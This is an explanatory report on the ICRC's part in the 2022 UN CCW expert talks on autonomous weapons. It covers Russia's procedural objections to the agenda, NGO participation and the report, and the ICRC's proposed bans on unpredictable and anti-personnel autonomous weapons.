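# The ICRC at the 2022 UN talks on autonomous weapons, and Russia's procedural objections

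## What were the 2022 talks, and what part could the ICRC play in them?

In March and July 2022, governments met at the United Nations in Geneva for two one-week sessions to consider whether the world needs new rules for autonomous weapon systems. They met as the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. The group is open to every state that has joined the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian body with a recognised role in promoting and developing the law of armed conflict, attended as an observer and argued for new binding law. Russia had invaded Ukraine on 24 February, eleven days before the first session opened, and its procedural objections took time from both sessions.

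### Autonomous weapons and the law of attack

An autonomous weapon system, in the ICRC's usage, is a weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. The ICRC's background paper (2021) also describes these as weapons that "fire themselves". One example is a warship's air defence system. Once the crew switch it to automatic mode, its sensors search for anything whose speed, direction and radar signature match those of an incoming missile (engineers call this stored description a "target profile"), and the gun fires when something matches. The crew chose to turn the system on and can usually turn it off again, but they did not choose which missile it would fire at or when. The ICRC distinguishes autonomous weapons from all others by whether a person chose the specific target.

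The definition does not depend on artificial intelligence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) acknowledges that a landmine meets it, though crudely. A drone that flies itself to a place where a human operator picks the target does not meet it, because only the navigation is autonomous. Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with an operator watching. In 2021 the ICRC was worried by a trend towards using them against more kinds of target, including people, over wider areas and longer periods, in towns, and with machine-learning software whose behaviour the user could not predict.

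International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how armed forces fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting. Three of its rules matter most to anyone who launches an attack. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a less harmful method, or calling off the attack when the facts change.

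On the open sea, with no airliner near, the warship's crew can satisfy all this fairly easily. Suppose instead that a unit releases a loitering munition over a town. This small armed drone circles until it finds a target, and its target profile is the outline of a truck. A truck carrying shells to the front has the same outline the next morning when it is carrying flour and is no longer a lawful target.

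The ICRC holds that legal duties fall on people, never on the machine. In its view, because users will not know which object will trigger a strike, they must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of the 2022 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bruun reports that France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that international humanitarian law (IHL) does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines might even improve compliance. All sides accepted that IHL applies to these weapons, but they disagreed on whether it already gives commanders enough guidance, and therefore on whether a new treaty is needed.

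### The CCW and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty whose main text contains general provisions. Its bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon, and states can choose which protocols to join. The ICRC's *Views and Recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference* (2021) traces this arrangement to the diplomatic conference of 1974–1977, which updated the Geneva Conventions but left out rules on specific weapons, a gap the CCW filled. The protocols now cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, among other things. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated in this forum would be Protocol VI, and several states submitted a draft under that name in 2022.

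Supporters of such a protocol often cite Protocol IV of 1995, which prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. States agreed it before armies had begun using such lasers widely, and the ICRC (2026) has urged them to do the same for autonomous weapons. The comparison is limited because a blinding laser is one device with one effect, whereas autonomy is a way of operating that engineers can build into many kinds of weapon, some of which navies have relied on for years. The CCW parties also failed to conclude a protocol on anti-vehicle mines despite trying between 2003 and 2006, and 25 of them instead issued a declaration of measures that each would take nationally.

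At the end of 2021, the CCW had 125 High Contracting Parties, the states that have joined it (Klare, 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*). They decide by consensus, which in CCW practice means that a decision passes only if no party objects. A single state can therefore block a proposal at several stages. The GGE can only make recommendations, not law, and it needs consensus even to adopt its own report. That report goes to a meeting of the High Contracting Parties, who need consensus to open negotiations and again to adopt a text. Even then, a protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it.

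States that want a treaty put up with this mainly because China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States all belong to the CCW. Rules that these countries had accepted would apply to the armed forces most likely to field these weapons. Brazil, which wants binding rules, still credited the GGE with this advantage in November 2024, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, but it added that the presence of every major player could not excuse indefinite delay.

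### Eight years of talks, 2014–2021

The parties began discussing these weapons at informal expert meetings in 2014. In December 2016 their Fifth Review Conference set up the GGE, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the GGE produced its main result, a list of eleven guiding principles. Among them were that IHL applies to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force, and that the law requires some interaction between human and machine, though the amount was left unspecified. The parties then told the GGE to work on the "normative and operational framework", a phrase that could cover a treaty, a manual or a restatement of existing law.

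After the pandemic disrupted its work in 2020, the GGE met for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year. The chair, Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, put forward a paper that he hoped would become agreed recommendations. According to Bruun, delegations could not agree even on what the talks were about. CCW documents speak of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). India, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping "lethal", but most others wanted to drop it because using a weapon can break the law without killing anyone. Most delegations also wanted "human control" as the legal standard, but others, including Canada, Israel and the United States, opposed the term.

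The last session of the year, on 2–8 December, ended with a report of a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that "no consensus was reached" on conclusions or recommendations. Pecsteen issued the substance as a chair's summary on his own responsibility, which committed no government to anything. Boulanin, in the next year's SIPRI yearbook chapter, also titled *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, attributes much of the failure to Russia and a handful of others, particularly India and Cuba. But Bruun lists Cuba among the states that had called for a binding treaty, so opposition to Pecsteen's draft did not always mean opposition to new law.

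### The fight over the 2022 mandate

The Sixth Review Conference opened in Geneva on 13 December 2021, five days after that collapse, and had to decide what the GGE should do next. Pecsteen had proposed a mandate to work towards an "instrument". Brazil, Chile and Mexico wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, as did the African Group and a cross-regional group that included the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Palestine. The United States objected that using the word "instrument" would prejudge the outcome. Russia rejected the whole approach and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

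Klare groups Russia with the United States as states that refused a binding agreement and preferred a code of conduct. In Bruun's more detailed account, the code of conduct was an American proposal, while Russia held that existing IHL was sufficient, opposed any new norms, and would accept at most a non-binding manual or compendium.

Delegates worked out a compromise behind closed doors, and the conference adopted it on 17 December. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) reproduces the text. The GGE was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and could take into account "the example of existing protocols" and "other options". It was to bring in legal, military and technological expertise, guided by international law and "relevant ethical perspectives". It got ten days, though most delegations had wanted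 15 or 20.

The reference to existing protocols helped treaty supporters, because a protocol is binding law and a state could now propose a draft of one within the mandate, though no one was obliged to negotiate over it. Bruun considers agreement on any mandate something of an achievement after the events of early December. Boulanin is more critical and thinks the text mostly renewed the old mandate with minor adjustments, which is close to what Russia had asked for.

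Many of the delegates who accepted the compromise disliked it. Austria told the conference that the argument for "something being better than nothing" was not very convincing on so urgent a matter, and Palestine said that postponement gave weapons developers more time. The United States defended the procedure, saying that disappointment was not failure and that multilateralism consisted of recognising differences while continuing to work towards consensus. Acheson (2021) reports these exchanges in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*. Acheson writes for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a ban, and regards consensus in the CCW as a veto for heavily armed states. Sixteen states, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, made a similar point in milder terms, declaring jointly that a government should use a veto "responsibly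 and seldom". Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they would consider pursuing a treaty elsewhere.

### The ICRC's seat in the room

The ICRC is not a state, so it cannot be a High Contracting Party. It has no vote at CCW meetings and cannot block consensus, but it does have a secure place in the discussion. Rule 48 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) admits its representatives as observers to the deliberations of the conference and its subsidiary bodies, in particular so that the conference can draw on the ICRC's expertise. Non-governmental organisations have weaker rights under a separate rule. They may attend public meetings and submit papers, but they may speak only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting agrees. The United Nations rules for the conference that wrote the CCW had already given the ICRC its own entry.

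In 2022 the GGE and the ICRC's participation in it were governed by the rules of the Sixth Review Conference. The ICRC could ask for the floor, comment on the chair's drafts and circulate papers, as it had done before the Review Conference itself. This standing is not fully secure, because the parties must confirm the rules at the start of a meeting, which also requires consensus. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reports that in November 2023 Russia objected to observers, including the ICRC, speaking in formal session.

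States listen to the ICRC on weapons law partly because of its history. The Geneva Conventions originated with the ICRC, which was founded in 1863, and the ICRC (2021) says its mission includes strengthening humanitarian law as well as helping victims of war. The ICRC (2025) also says it played an important role in developing the CCW and its protocols. Austria had said much the same to the other parties in 2024, when it called the ICRC and non-governmental groups instrumental in creating them.

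The ICRC had also studied this subject more than most governments had. It first raised concerns about autonomous weapons publicly in 2011, called for international limits from 2015, and in 2020 published a study with SIPRI on what human control would involve in practice. For years it left open whether those limits should take the form of law, policy or shared practice. In May 2021 it recommended legally binding rules that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others.

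Bruun treats that announcement as significant but notes that several states, many of them major military powers, continued to warn against premature regulation. Other states had doubts too. When the GGE discussed the ICRC's proposals to limit autonomous weapons to certain kinds of target, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland (the ICRC's host country) questioned whether the proposals were legally feasible.

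### The 2022 calendar

The parties appointed the chair for 2022 by a written silence procedure, under which a nomination stands unless a state objects before a deadline. No state objected, and Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, Brazil's special representative to the Conference on Disarmament, became chair on 11 February. The GGE's first session ran from 7 to 11 March. Damico then held informal talks with delegations for two days in late April and four in June, before the second session opened on 25 July. Seventy-three High Contracting Parties, including Russia and Ukraine, took part over the year, and they had until 29 July to agree on a report.

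## What did Russia object to, and what did it cost the talks?

In March 2022 Russia refused to let the GGE adopt an agenda, saying that sanctions made it too hard for its experts to reach Geneva. In July it let the GGE adopt one, but objected to the participation of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), to how the GGE's report described the March session, and to most of the chair's draft conclusions. The March dispute took up two of the year's ten meeting days and led the GGE to hold another three off the record. The effect of the July disputes is harder to measure because other states were also seeking cuts to the chair's text.

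The fullest accounts come from campaigners for a treaty, especially Acheson, who reported on both sessions and openly considers Russia's conduct absurd. Three other sources allow some checking. The United Nations report of the session is the only text that every delegation accepted, including Russia, so it gives little detail about who did what. Boulanin used the UN's video recordings and an interview with a Chilean diplomat, but cites Acheson for some of the July quarrels. Iwamoto's *Trends in Discussion on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) Regulations* (2023) is a daily record in Japanese with far more detail on the draft report, but its account of the March session comes from Acheson, and some of its July passages closely resemble Acheson's. Even where all these sources agree, they may provide less independent confirmation than it seems.

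### March: two days without an agenda

Ambassador Damico opened the session on Monday 7 March. A formal meeting must adopt its agenda before doing anything else, and under the consensus rule a single objection can block adoption. According to Boulanin, most delegations used their statements that day to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia responded forcefully and asked the GGE to postpone the meeting for several reasons. All the accounts mention its complaint of discrimination, which was that some Russian experts could not fly directly from Moscow to Geneva because of Western sanctions.

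Russia's own wording is mostly missing from these accounts. Acheson (2022), in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror*, quotes only the words "discriminated against", and Boulanin paraphrases. Russia's argument was perhaps a little better than its opponents allowed. Under its mandate, the GGE was to promote "the widest possible participation" of the parties, and the talks lose something when a major military power's specialists do not attend. But the mandate tied participation to the CCW's sponsorship programme, which helps delegates attend, and did not require any state's experts to be present for the group to meet.

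Other delegations disputed Russia's account. Germany said that Ukraine was the victim and that the sanctions were a consequence of an illegal war. It argued that travel from Moscow was less convenient but still possible, so Russia had chosen not to send anyone from its capital. Switzerland, the host country, said it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. The United Kingdom recalled that it and a few other states had not held up the Review Conference the previous December when pandemic rules kept them away. No account records a Russian answer to Germany or Switzerland.

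The argument continued through Tuesday. The United Nations' *2022 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2022) lists a half-hour sitting on Monday, from 15:00, and the United Nations entry for Tuesday lists one of just under two hours. The listing is probably incomplete, since most delegations could hardly have condemned an invasion in thirty minutes, but short sittings are consistent with a meeting that had nothing left it was allowed to discuss. New Zealand told the others that their inability to manage the situation "must look increasingly bizarre" from outside. Stop Killer Robots, an NGO coalition campaigning for a treaty, calculated that the GGE had spent 20 per cent of its time for the year debating whether to begin.

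### What changed when the meeting became informal

On Wednesday 9 March Damico turned the session into an informal meeting. The normal rules of procedure do not govern informal meetings, so delegations could start talking without an adopted agenda. Boulanin describes this as the chair's decision. Acheson writes that Russia permitted it and insisted on switching off the webcast. Acheson is the only independent source for the webcast claim, since Iwamoto repeats it from Acheson. The United Nations report confirms that the meetings of 9–11 March were informal but does not explain why. It also dates the adoption of the agenda to 25 July, which confirms the campaigners' central claim that the GGE had not adopted it in March.

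In a statement on 10 March, the EU (2022) told the chair that formal discussions put official views on record, make the talks transparent, and include international organisations and civil society. From Wednesday to Friday there was no official record of any government's position or of anything the ICRC said. NGO staff who had not travelled to Geneva and officials in national capitals could not follow the meeting, the same harm Russia said its own experts had suffered. Acheson had to rely on second-hand accounts of those three days, which is why many sentences about them contain the word "reportedly".

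Delegations still made some use of the three days, discussing three proposals: a set of good practices led by the United States, a British plan for a manual on existing law, and a ten-state "roadmap" towards a protocol. The sponsors had submitted them just before or during the session, so delegations spent much of the time on clarifying questions. Boulanin reports that Russia stayed largely silent and spoke mainly to answer remarks about Ukraine. On Friday afternoon, Switzerland read out a statement for 23 states, which warned that the CCW had to produce a substantive outcome if it was "to remain a viable forum" on the subject.

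Damico held six days of informal online meetings between the sessions, which nominally made up for the lost hours but lacked the standing of formal talks. By the end of June, according to Iwamoto, the United States was complaining of low enthusiasm and poor attendance.

### July: NGOs and the record of March

The second session began better. On Monday 25 July the GGE adopted its agenda and confirmed the rules of procedure, and Russia had sent a full delegation. Damico, the chair, had also tabled a draft report (Acheson 2022, *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*). His programme of work gave most of Monday to the proposals themselves and the rest of the week to the report. Boulanin holds that Russia's interventions on procedure significantly cut the time for detailed exchanges. They no doubt did, but Damico had already planned very little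 time for those exchanges.

The argument over NGOs began on Thursday 28 July, when an NGO speaker took the floor to urge the GGE to mention human rights law in the report. Russia raised a point of order, which lets a delegation interrupt a meeting to say that its rules are being broken. Russia argued that under rule 49 civil society could speak but could not propose changes to a text. The objection had some basis, because the rules do give NGOs weaker rights than the ICRC has. Several states replied that they could not remember a meeting at which NGOs had been barred from commenting on a draft report. Damico ruled that established practice allowed NGOs to participate fully, and when Russia persisted he treated this as an appeal against his ruling. Many delegations backed him. Overturning the ruling required consensus, so this time the consensus rule worked against the objecting state. Iwamoto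 records that Damico found no such consensus and gave the NGO the floor.

Russia objected again the next evening. Damico had spent Friday in private talks with delegations, and the full meeting resumed only after 17:00, in a different room and without interpreters. Russia maintained that this made it an informal meeting, which NGOs had no right to attend. *Road to nowhere* (Acheson, 2022) lists eleven states that spoke up for the NGOs, among them the United States, Pakistan, South Africa and Costa Rica, and notes that NGOs had attended similar late sessions when the GGE adopted its reports in 2018 and 2019. Damico kept to his ruling, and the NGOs stayed.

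Meanwhile, delegations were arguing about how the report should describe the March meetings. Acheson (2022), in *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum*, reports that Russia wanted it to say that nobody had objected to meeting informally, although almost everyone had objected over two days. Russia also wanted the report to state that the only substantive discussions of the year had taken place on 25 and 26 July. Others answered that the GGE had discussed substance in March, in the online meetings and throughout that week. Russia replied that informal discussions could not go into a formal report. The United States suggested explaining that the March meetings had been informal because Russia had blocked the agenda, but Russia objected to that too.

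Russia got a good part of what it wanted. The report mentions the informal days in March without giving the reason for them, and it dates the discussion of proposals to 25 and 26 July. It omits the claim that nobody had objected and the word "only", but it lists the online meetings. Iwamoto takes the wording to mean that the March discussions have no official standing. Russia had first prevented a formal meeting, then used the lack of one to keep three days of debate out of the report's account.

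### What the GGE removed from its report

According to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, the procedural sections of the chair's 25 July draft were revised on 28 July and the whole text on 29 July. In the comparison below, the left side follows Boulanin's summary of the draft and Iwamoto's notes on the debate over each paragraph, and the right side follows the report that the GGE adopted on the evening of 29 July.

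| Subject | Draft of 25 July | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Standing of the measures | The GGE "endorsed" the elements that followed (para. 16) | The GGE "considered proposals and discussed" possible measures (para. 16) |
| Weapons to rule out | Among others, weapons whose effects in an attack nobody could anticipate or control (para. 17) | No equivalent |
| Limits on other weapons | Limits on duration, area and scale; self-destruction or self-deactivation; steps against risk and bias (para. 18) | No equivalent |
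| Human involvement | Human judgement, made in good faith and in context, as a requirement of IHL (para. 19) | People who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL (para. 19) |
| State responsibility | States answer for internationally wrongful acts (para. 20) | Same principle (para. 19) |
| Legal review of new weapons | A paragraph on national reviews (para. 21) | No equivalent |

The adopted paragraph 17 lists the options delegations had proposed: binding instruments, a non-binding instrument, clarification of existing duties, prohibitions and regulations based on IHL, and no further legal measures. It shows that states disagreed, but not which options had more support. Paragraph 18 affirms that the right to choose weapons in war is not unlimited and that international law and ethical perspectives should guide the GGE. The parties had accepted both principles long before.

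The GGE deleted almost all the substance of draft paragraphs 17 to 22. Iwamoto writes that it deleted all of it, but the principle of state responsibility survived. The deletions included every sentence that would have helped a government decide whether a particular weapon was acceptable, or how long and over what area a commander might leave it running. The GGE recommended only that it "intensify" its consideration of proposals in the year ahead, under a mandate otherwise much like the old one. Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) put the cost of the meetings at more than 300,000 US dollars and complained that the only agreement reached was that they had taken place.

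### How far Russia was responsible

Russia is the only state named in the sources as having refused the agenda in March, and almost everyone in the room objected to its position.

In July, Cuba and India sometimes echoed Russia's comments on procedure, according to Boulanin, and Acheson reports that India backed Russia on the NGO question on 28 July. Boulanin adds that Russia, Cuba and to some extent India were critical of most of the draft, though the chapter relies on Acheson here. Iwamoto does record that India asked the GGE to delete paragraph 22 because there was no agreement on the measures it referred to. In *Road to nowhere*, Acheson blames the deletions on "a tiny handful of states" without naming them.

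States that wanted a treaty also objected to the draft. Pakistan asked the GGE to drop the passage on assessing and reducing risk because it thought such language implied that these weapons could be used lawfully (Acheson, 2022, *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems*). Chile and Mexico wanted the same passage removed. They also wanted to delete the words "good faith", which they feared would let people escape accountability. Although these states were trying to make the text stricter, while Russia was trying to stop it from prohibiting anything, each of their requests also made it harder for Damico to find wording that nobody would refuse.

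Russia did not cause all of the lost time. Norway, the Netherlands, Germany and four other states had circulated a paper asking the chair to describe the CCW as the only proper place to discuss autonomous weapons. Article 36 says the proposal failed to win American support and wasted half a day. Article 36, a member of Stop Killer Robots, wanted the talks to move elsewhere, so it was unlikely to view the paper favourably. But Iwamoto also describes a debate on 26 July over whether the CCW was "the" or "an" appropriate forum, with Argentina, France, India and South Korea insisting on "the". The GGE then dropped the sentence.

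Accounts also differ on the dispute over the number of meeting days for 2023. Acheson reports that most participants asked for 20 and Russia insisted on ten. Iwamoto reports that Germany proposed 20 and Russia ten, but that Chile, Mexico and Pakistan agreed to ten. The GGE left the question to the November meeting of the parties, where the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany again wanted 20, but the parties settled on ten.

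Russia was the main obstacle, but the draft might have failed even without its objections. Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a text can keep quiet while another objects. Acheson noted on the first day in July that other states had previously supported Russia's view that no new rules were necessary, and that not all of them took part in that day's discussion. Stop Killer Robots named only Russia in the headline of *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022), but blamed "the most militarized states" in the text.

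### The same objection in 2024 and 2026

Russia kept raising the question of who may speak. At the parties' annual meeting in November 2024, it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless NGOs spoke only once each, informally, after states had finished with every substantive item, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". It called the existing rules on observers vague. Austria answered that any delegation could already raise a point of order against a political speech, and Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the power to reinterpret the rules so drastically. Varella reports that the chair gave up after several hours behind closed doors, and the meeting ran informally for all three days.

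In November 2026 Russia targeted the European Union, which had often used its speaking time as an observer to condemn the war in Ukraine. Russia accused the EU of abusing its status "to politicise the discussion". It demanded that all observers speak in a single slot at the end of the day, and that the chair end the slot if any party complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Two meetings on existing CCW protocols closed without agendas on 12 and 13 November, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (2026), a newsletter article from the advocacy group Lex International. The Seventh Review Conference opened the following Monday, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) confirms that Russia blocked its agenda too. The conference still reached a decision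 on autonomous weapons by the end of the week. Russia's terms covered every observer organisation, so they would have restricted the ICRC to the same slot and let any one state cut it off by complaining.

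## What did the ICRC ask for in March and July 2022, and why?

In both months the ICRC asked for the three rules it had first proposed on 12 May 2021. It wanted states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, ban those designed or used to apply force against people, and restrict all the others. The wording of the rules barely changed between May 2021 and July 2022. For the March session the ICRC wrote a defence of the rules against the usual objections, and after the July session it criticised the GGE's report.

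### The ban on unpredictable weapons

This ban builds on customary IHL, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty and already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in its normal circumstances of use, users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC reasons that users who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot limit its effects.

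Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, and becomes more so when the attack covers a larger area, lasts longer or takes place among more people and vehicles. Machine learning adds another kind of unpredictability, because the software builds its own model from data and often nobody can explain why it classed one shape as a tank and another as a bus. Some systems also keep learning after activation, so a weapon may no longer behave as it did when the lawyers approved it. The ICRC argues that in such cases neither the lawyers nor the commander could reasonably determine whether the weapon was lawful. Nor could anyone explain afterwards why it had struck a particular person, which a court would need to know before holding someone responsible.

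The ICRC has not settled how many weapons this ban would cover. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Davison, the organisation's senior scientific and policy adviser, includes weapons that learn their targets during use "and perhaps machine learning-controlled autonomous weapons in general". Whether the ban includes that last group could greatly change its scope, because many developers want to use machine learning. The ICRC apparently left out the "perhaps" at the GGE's informal talks in early June 2022. *Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2022) reports that the ban it recommended there covered weapons whose targeting functions are controlled by machine learning. The ICRC used the "perhaps" again in a statement after another GGE session.

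Ireland raised the main objection to bans of this kind on 27 July, while the GGE was debating the chair's draft. Acheson reports Ireland as saying that "Weapons that are illegal are illegal" and that repeating this would not satisfy the GGE's mandate or the public. If customary law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, a treaty that forbids them again adds little. The ICRC answers that a treaty would clarify which autonomous weapons count as indiscriminate. That would help only if the treaty said how much understanding is "sufficient", which the ICRC left for later discussion with states.

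### The ban on targeting people

The legal argument for this ban is that a person's status depends on conduct. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is protected, and a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting is not. To tell the difference, someone has to assess what a person is doing, with what intent and effect. People surrender and react to wounds in too many ways for engineers to put into a target profile, and their status can change between a weapon's launch and its strike. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. It does not say that every use would be illegal, which may be why it also relies so heavily on ethics.

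The ICRC's ethical argument is that only a person can bear moral responsibility for a killing. If a soldier releases a weapon and a sensor reading later determines whom it kills, nobody has deliberated about that death or recognised the victim as a human being. The process also leaves no room for restraint, whereas a soldier who may lawfully shoot can still decide not to.

Several governments disputed this in June. The United States said that weapons that select and engage targets already exist and that "no one" calls them unethical. France said that law and ethics are distinct systems and that ethics cannot be "imposed" on the legal order. According to Acheson and Pytlak, the ICRC replied that IHL is not static and that a system that detects missiles is different from one that selects human beings.

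The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is blurred because warships and tanks have crews. An autonomous weapon that sinks a warship also kills people because a target profile matched. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns extend to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, and calls them "most acute" when people are the target. Its proposed ban therefore depends on whether a weapon targets people, rather than whether it kills them. The legal argument supports this limit, because a soldier may surrender while a warship remains a military objective. The argument from dignity alone would support a broader ban than the ICRC proposes.

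The other common objection is that machines might obey the law better than people. According to Iwamoto, Russia said on 25 July that autonomous weapons would avoid human error, prejudice and emotion, among other things. The ICRC had answered in 2021 that the right comparison is between a person attacking a target they have chosen and a person using a weapon that will find its own target, rather than between humans and machines. The second person knows less about what they are about to hit. This is true, but it does not prove that autonomous weapons kill more civilians, because people who choose their targets also misidentify them, and the ICRC gave no figures for either case. Its better argument is that armed forces could get much of the gain in precision without autonomy by using the same sensors and software to help a person aim.

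### Restrictions on all other autonomous weapons

For weapons outside the two bans, the ICRC proposed a combination of binding limits:

- on types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, military radars and warships
- on duration, area and scale (how long the weapon is active, where it can strike and how many times), so that the user can judge a specific attack
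- on situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, as on the high seas far from shipping lanes or inside a fenced military compound
- on the link between human and machine, so that someone supervises the weapon and can step in and switch it off in time.

All of these limits are based on how cautiously armed forces already used most autonomous weapons, and the ICRC wanted to make that caution compulsory before it weakened. Each limit either makes the situation less likely to change during an attack or gives the user a chance to respond if it does.

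Some of the military appeal of autonomy lies in escaping these limits. The ICRC's list of advantages claimed for autonomous weapons includes attacking when the enemy has jammed communications and operating swarms with few staff. If jamming has cut the link to a weapon, its user can neither supervise it nor call it off. The ICRC gave several of the limits as examples, introduced by "such as", and spoke of combining them, so a very short flight time might make up for a missing radio link. It did not say how such trade-offs would work. By August 2026 the ICRC (2026) was still asking the GGE to add a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, along with the ban on targeting people.

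### The March statement and whether anyone heard it

The ICRC set out its case for the first session in a statement titled *Autonomous weapons*. The page dates the meeting to 7–11 March 2021, but the year must be a mistake for 2022. The GGE did not meet in March 2021, and the ICRC quotes from the mandate that states agreed in December 2021. The ICRC also describes the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, an early agreement to give up small explosive projectiles, as made "154 years ago", which gives 2022.

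It is unclear whether an ICRC delegate read the statement out. The ICRC describes it as "prepared for" the meeting. It ends with the ICRC looking forward to discussions "during the rest of this week", so the ICRC presumably meant to deliver it near the start. Delegations spent the first two days arguing over the agenda. The United Nations report lists the ICRC as a participant but does not record individual speeches. Acheson mentions no ICRC speech, but had only second-hand accounts of the last three days.

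### Why general law needs specific rules

The ICRC began with the CCW's preamble, in which the parties affirm the need to continue codifying and developing the law of armed conflict. It argued that new rules would specify how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and address ethical concerns that IHL does not fully cover. Drawing on the Saint Petersburg Declaration, it said that states should fix the "technical limits" at which military necessity gives way to humanity, and added that developers of military technology should not set those limits alone. After eight years of talks, states still disagreed about the role of humans in applying the law, which the ICRC said "only underlines the need" for new rules.

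Russia and the United Kingdom drew the opposite conclusion in July, that existing IHL was adequate. Acheson reports that Russia saw no basis for treating autonomous weapons as so unique that they needed "restrictive regimes", and asked the next day why bans and restrictions should apply only to them. The ICRC had in effect answered this in late June, when it told the GGE's informal talks that all the risks flow from the way these weapons work, with no person choosing the specific target. *Building a foundation to protect humanity* (Varella and Pytlak, 2022) reports that the United States replied that not everyone considered these weapons inherently problematic.

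The ICRC has a good answer to Russia's question, since most weapons do not work this way. Its answer to a doubt India raised in early June, in response to Stop Killer Robots, is weaker. The campaign had argued that only negotiations could settle how much human control the law should require, as had happened with disputed terms in other treaties. India accepted that terms had become clearer elsewhere, but did not believe that negotiating made definitions easier to reach. The ICRC says that negotiations would provide "the opportunity to resolve" the open questions, but under a consensus rule any state that disagreed could keep them open.

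### Why principles and good practices would not be enough

Two of the proposals before the GGE in March, the American-led good practices and the British manual, would have led to non-binding texts. Without naming either, the ICRC asked whether principles in such texts would be precise enough to keep states from developing weapons that others consider illegal, and whether they would identify the conditions under which a commander could use an autonomous weapon lawfully. It also asked whether states would trust one another to honour the principles, and have some recourse if one did not. The ICRC concluded from the CCW's record that non-binding measures "alone" would be neither effective nor timely.

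Its point about precision is not very strong. A manual can be as detailed as its drafters like, while treaty language often stays vague so that governments can agree on it. The ICRC's own "sufficiently" is an example. The argument about trust is better, because a government can change a voluntary policy without breaking an obligation to anyone. Stop Killer Robots added in late June that each country could interpret voluntary practices differently.

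The United States replied in July that IHL had often developed through non-binding texts, citing the 2008 Montreux Document on private military companies, which the ICRC had helped Switzerland bring about. American delegates had also said in June that they saw good practices only as a way to learn what new standards states should develop, not as the whole solution. The United Kingdom warned that too much regulation could hold back AI that might help armed forces apply the law.

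Italy said that considering a treaty at that moment might frustrate hopes of universal rules. This is probably the hardest problem for the ICRC. If the United States and Russia stayed out of a protocol, it would not change their weapons, whereas good practices that the United States had drafted might at least influence American weapons.

In 2021 the ICRC had described non-binding texts, including political declarations, technical standards and military doctrine, as complementary to a treaty, and in March 2022 it said they would be most useful for putting new rules into practice. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a treaty or a non-binding text should come first. Iwamoto explains that supporters of a treaty feared a voluntary agreement would use up the political momentum for a binding one, but regards a voluntary agreement as perhaps the easiest compromise to reach.

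### Landmines and the evidence of harm

The ICRC also responded to the claim that there was too little evidence of humanitarian harm to justify new law. It said that weapons that strike without human intervention, sometimes called "victim-activated weapons", have existed for a long time. Landmines are the familiar example, and the harm they do to civilians is well documented. States responded with CCW limits in 1980 and stricter ones in 1996, and most then banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty. But the ICRC argued that those rules cover only mines and leave the underlying process "largely unaddressed" as engineers build it into other weapons.

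The history of mines supports two parts of the ICRC's proposal, the ban on targeting people and the limit on duration. Mines harm civilians because anyone's weight can set them off and because they stay in the ground for years after the soldiers have left. A loitering munition that searches for radar signals and has an hour of fuel also strikes without its user choosing the target, but its trigger is more selective and it is active for far less time. Mines are a much weaker precedent for rules on weapons that target radars at sea, or on machine learning.

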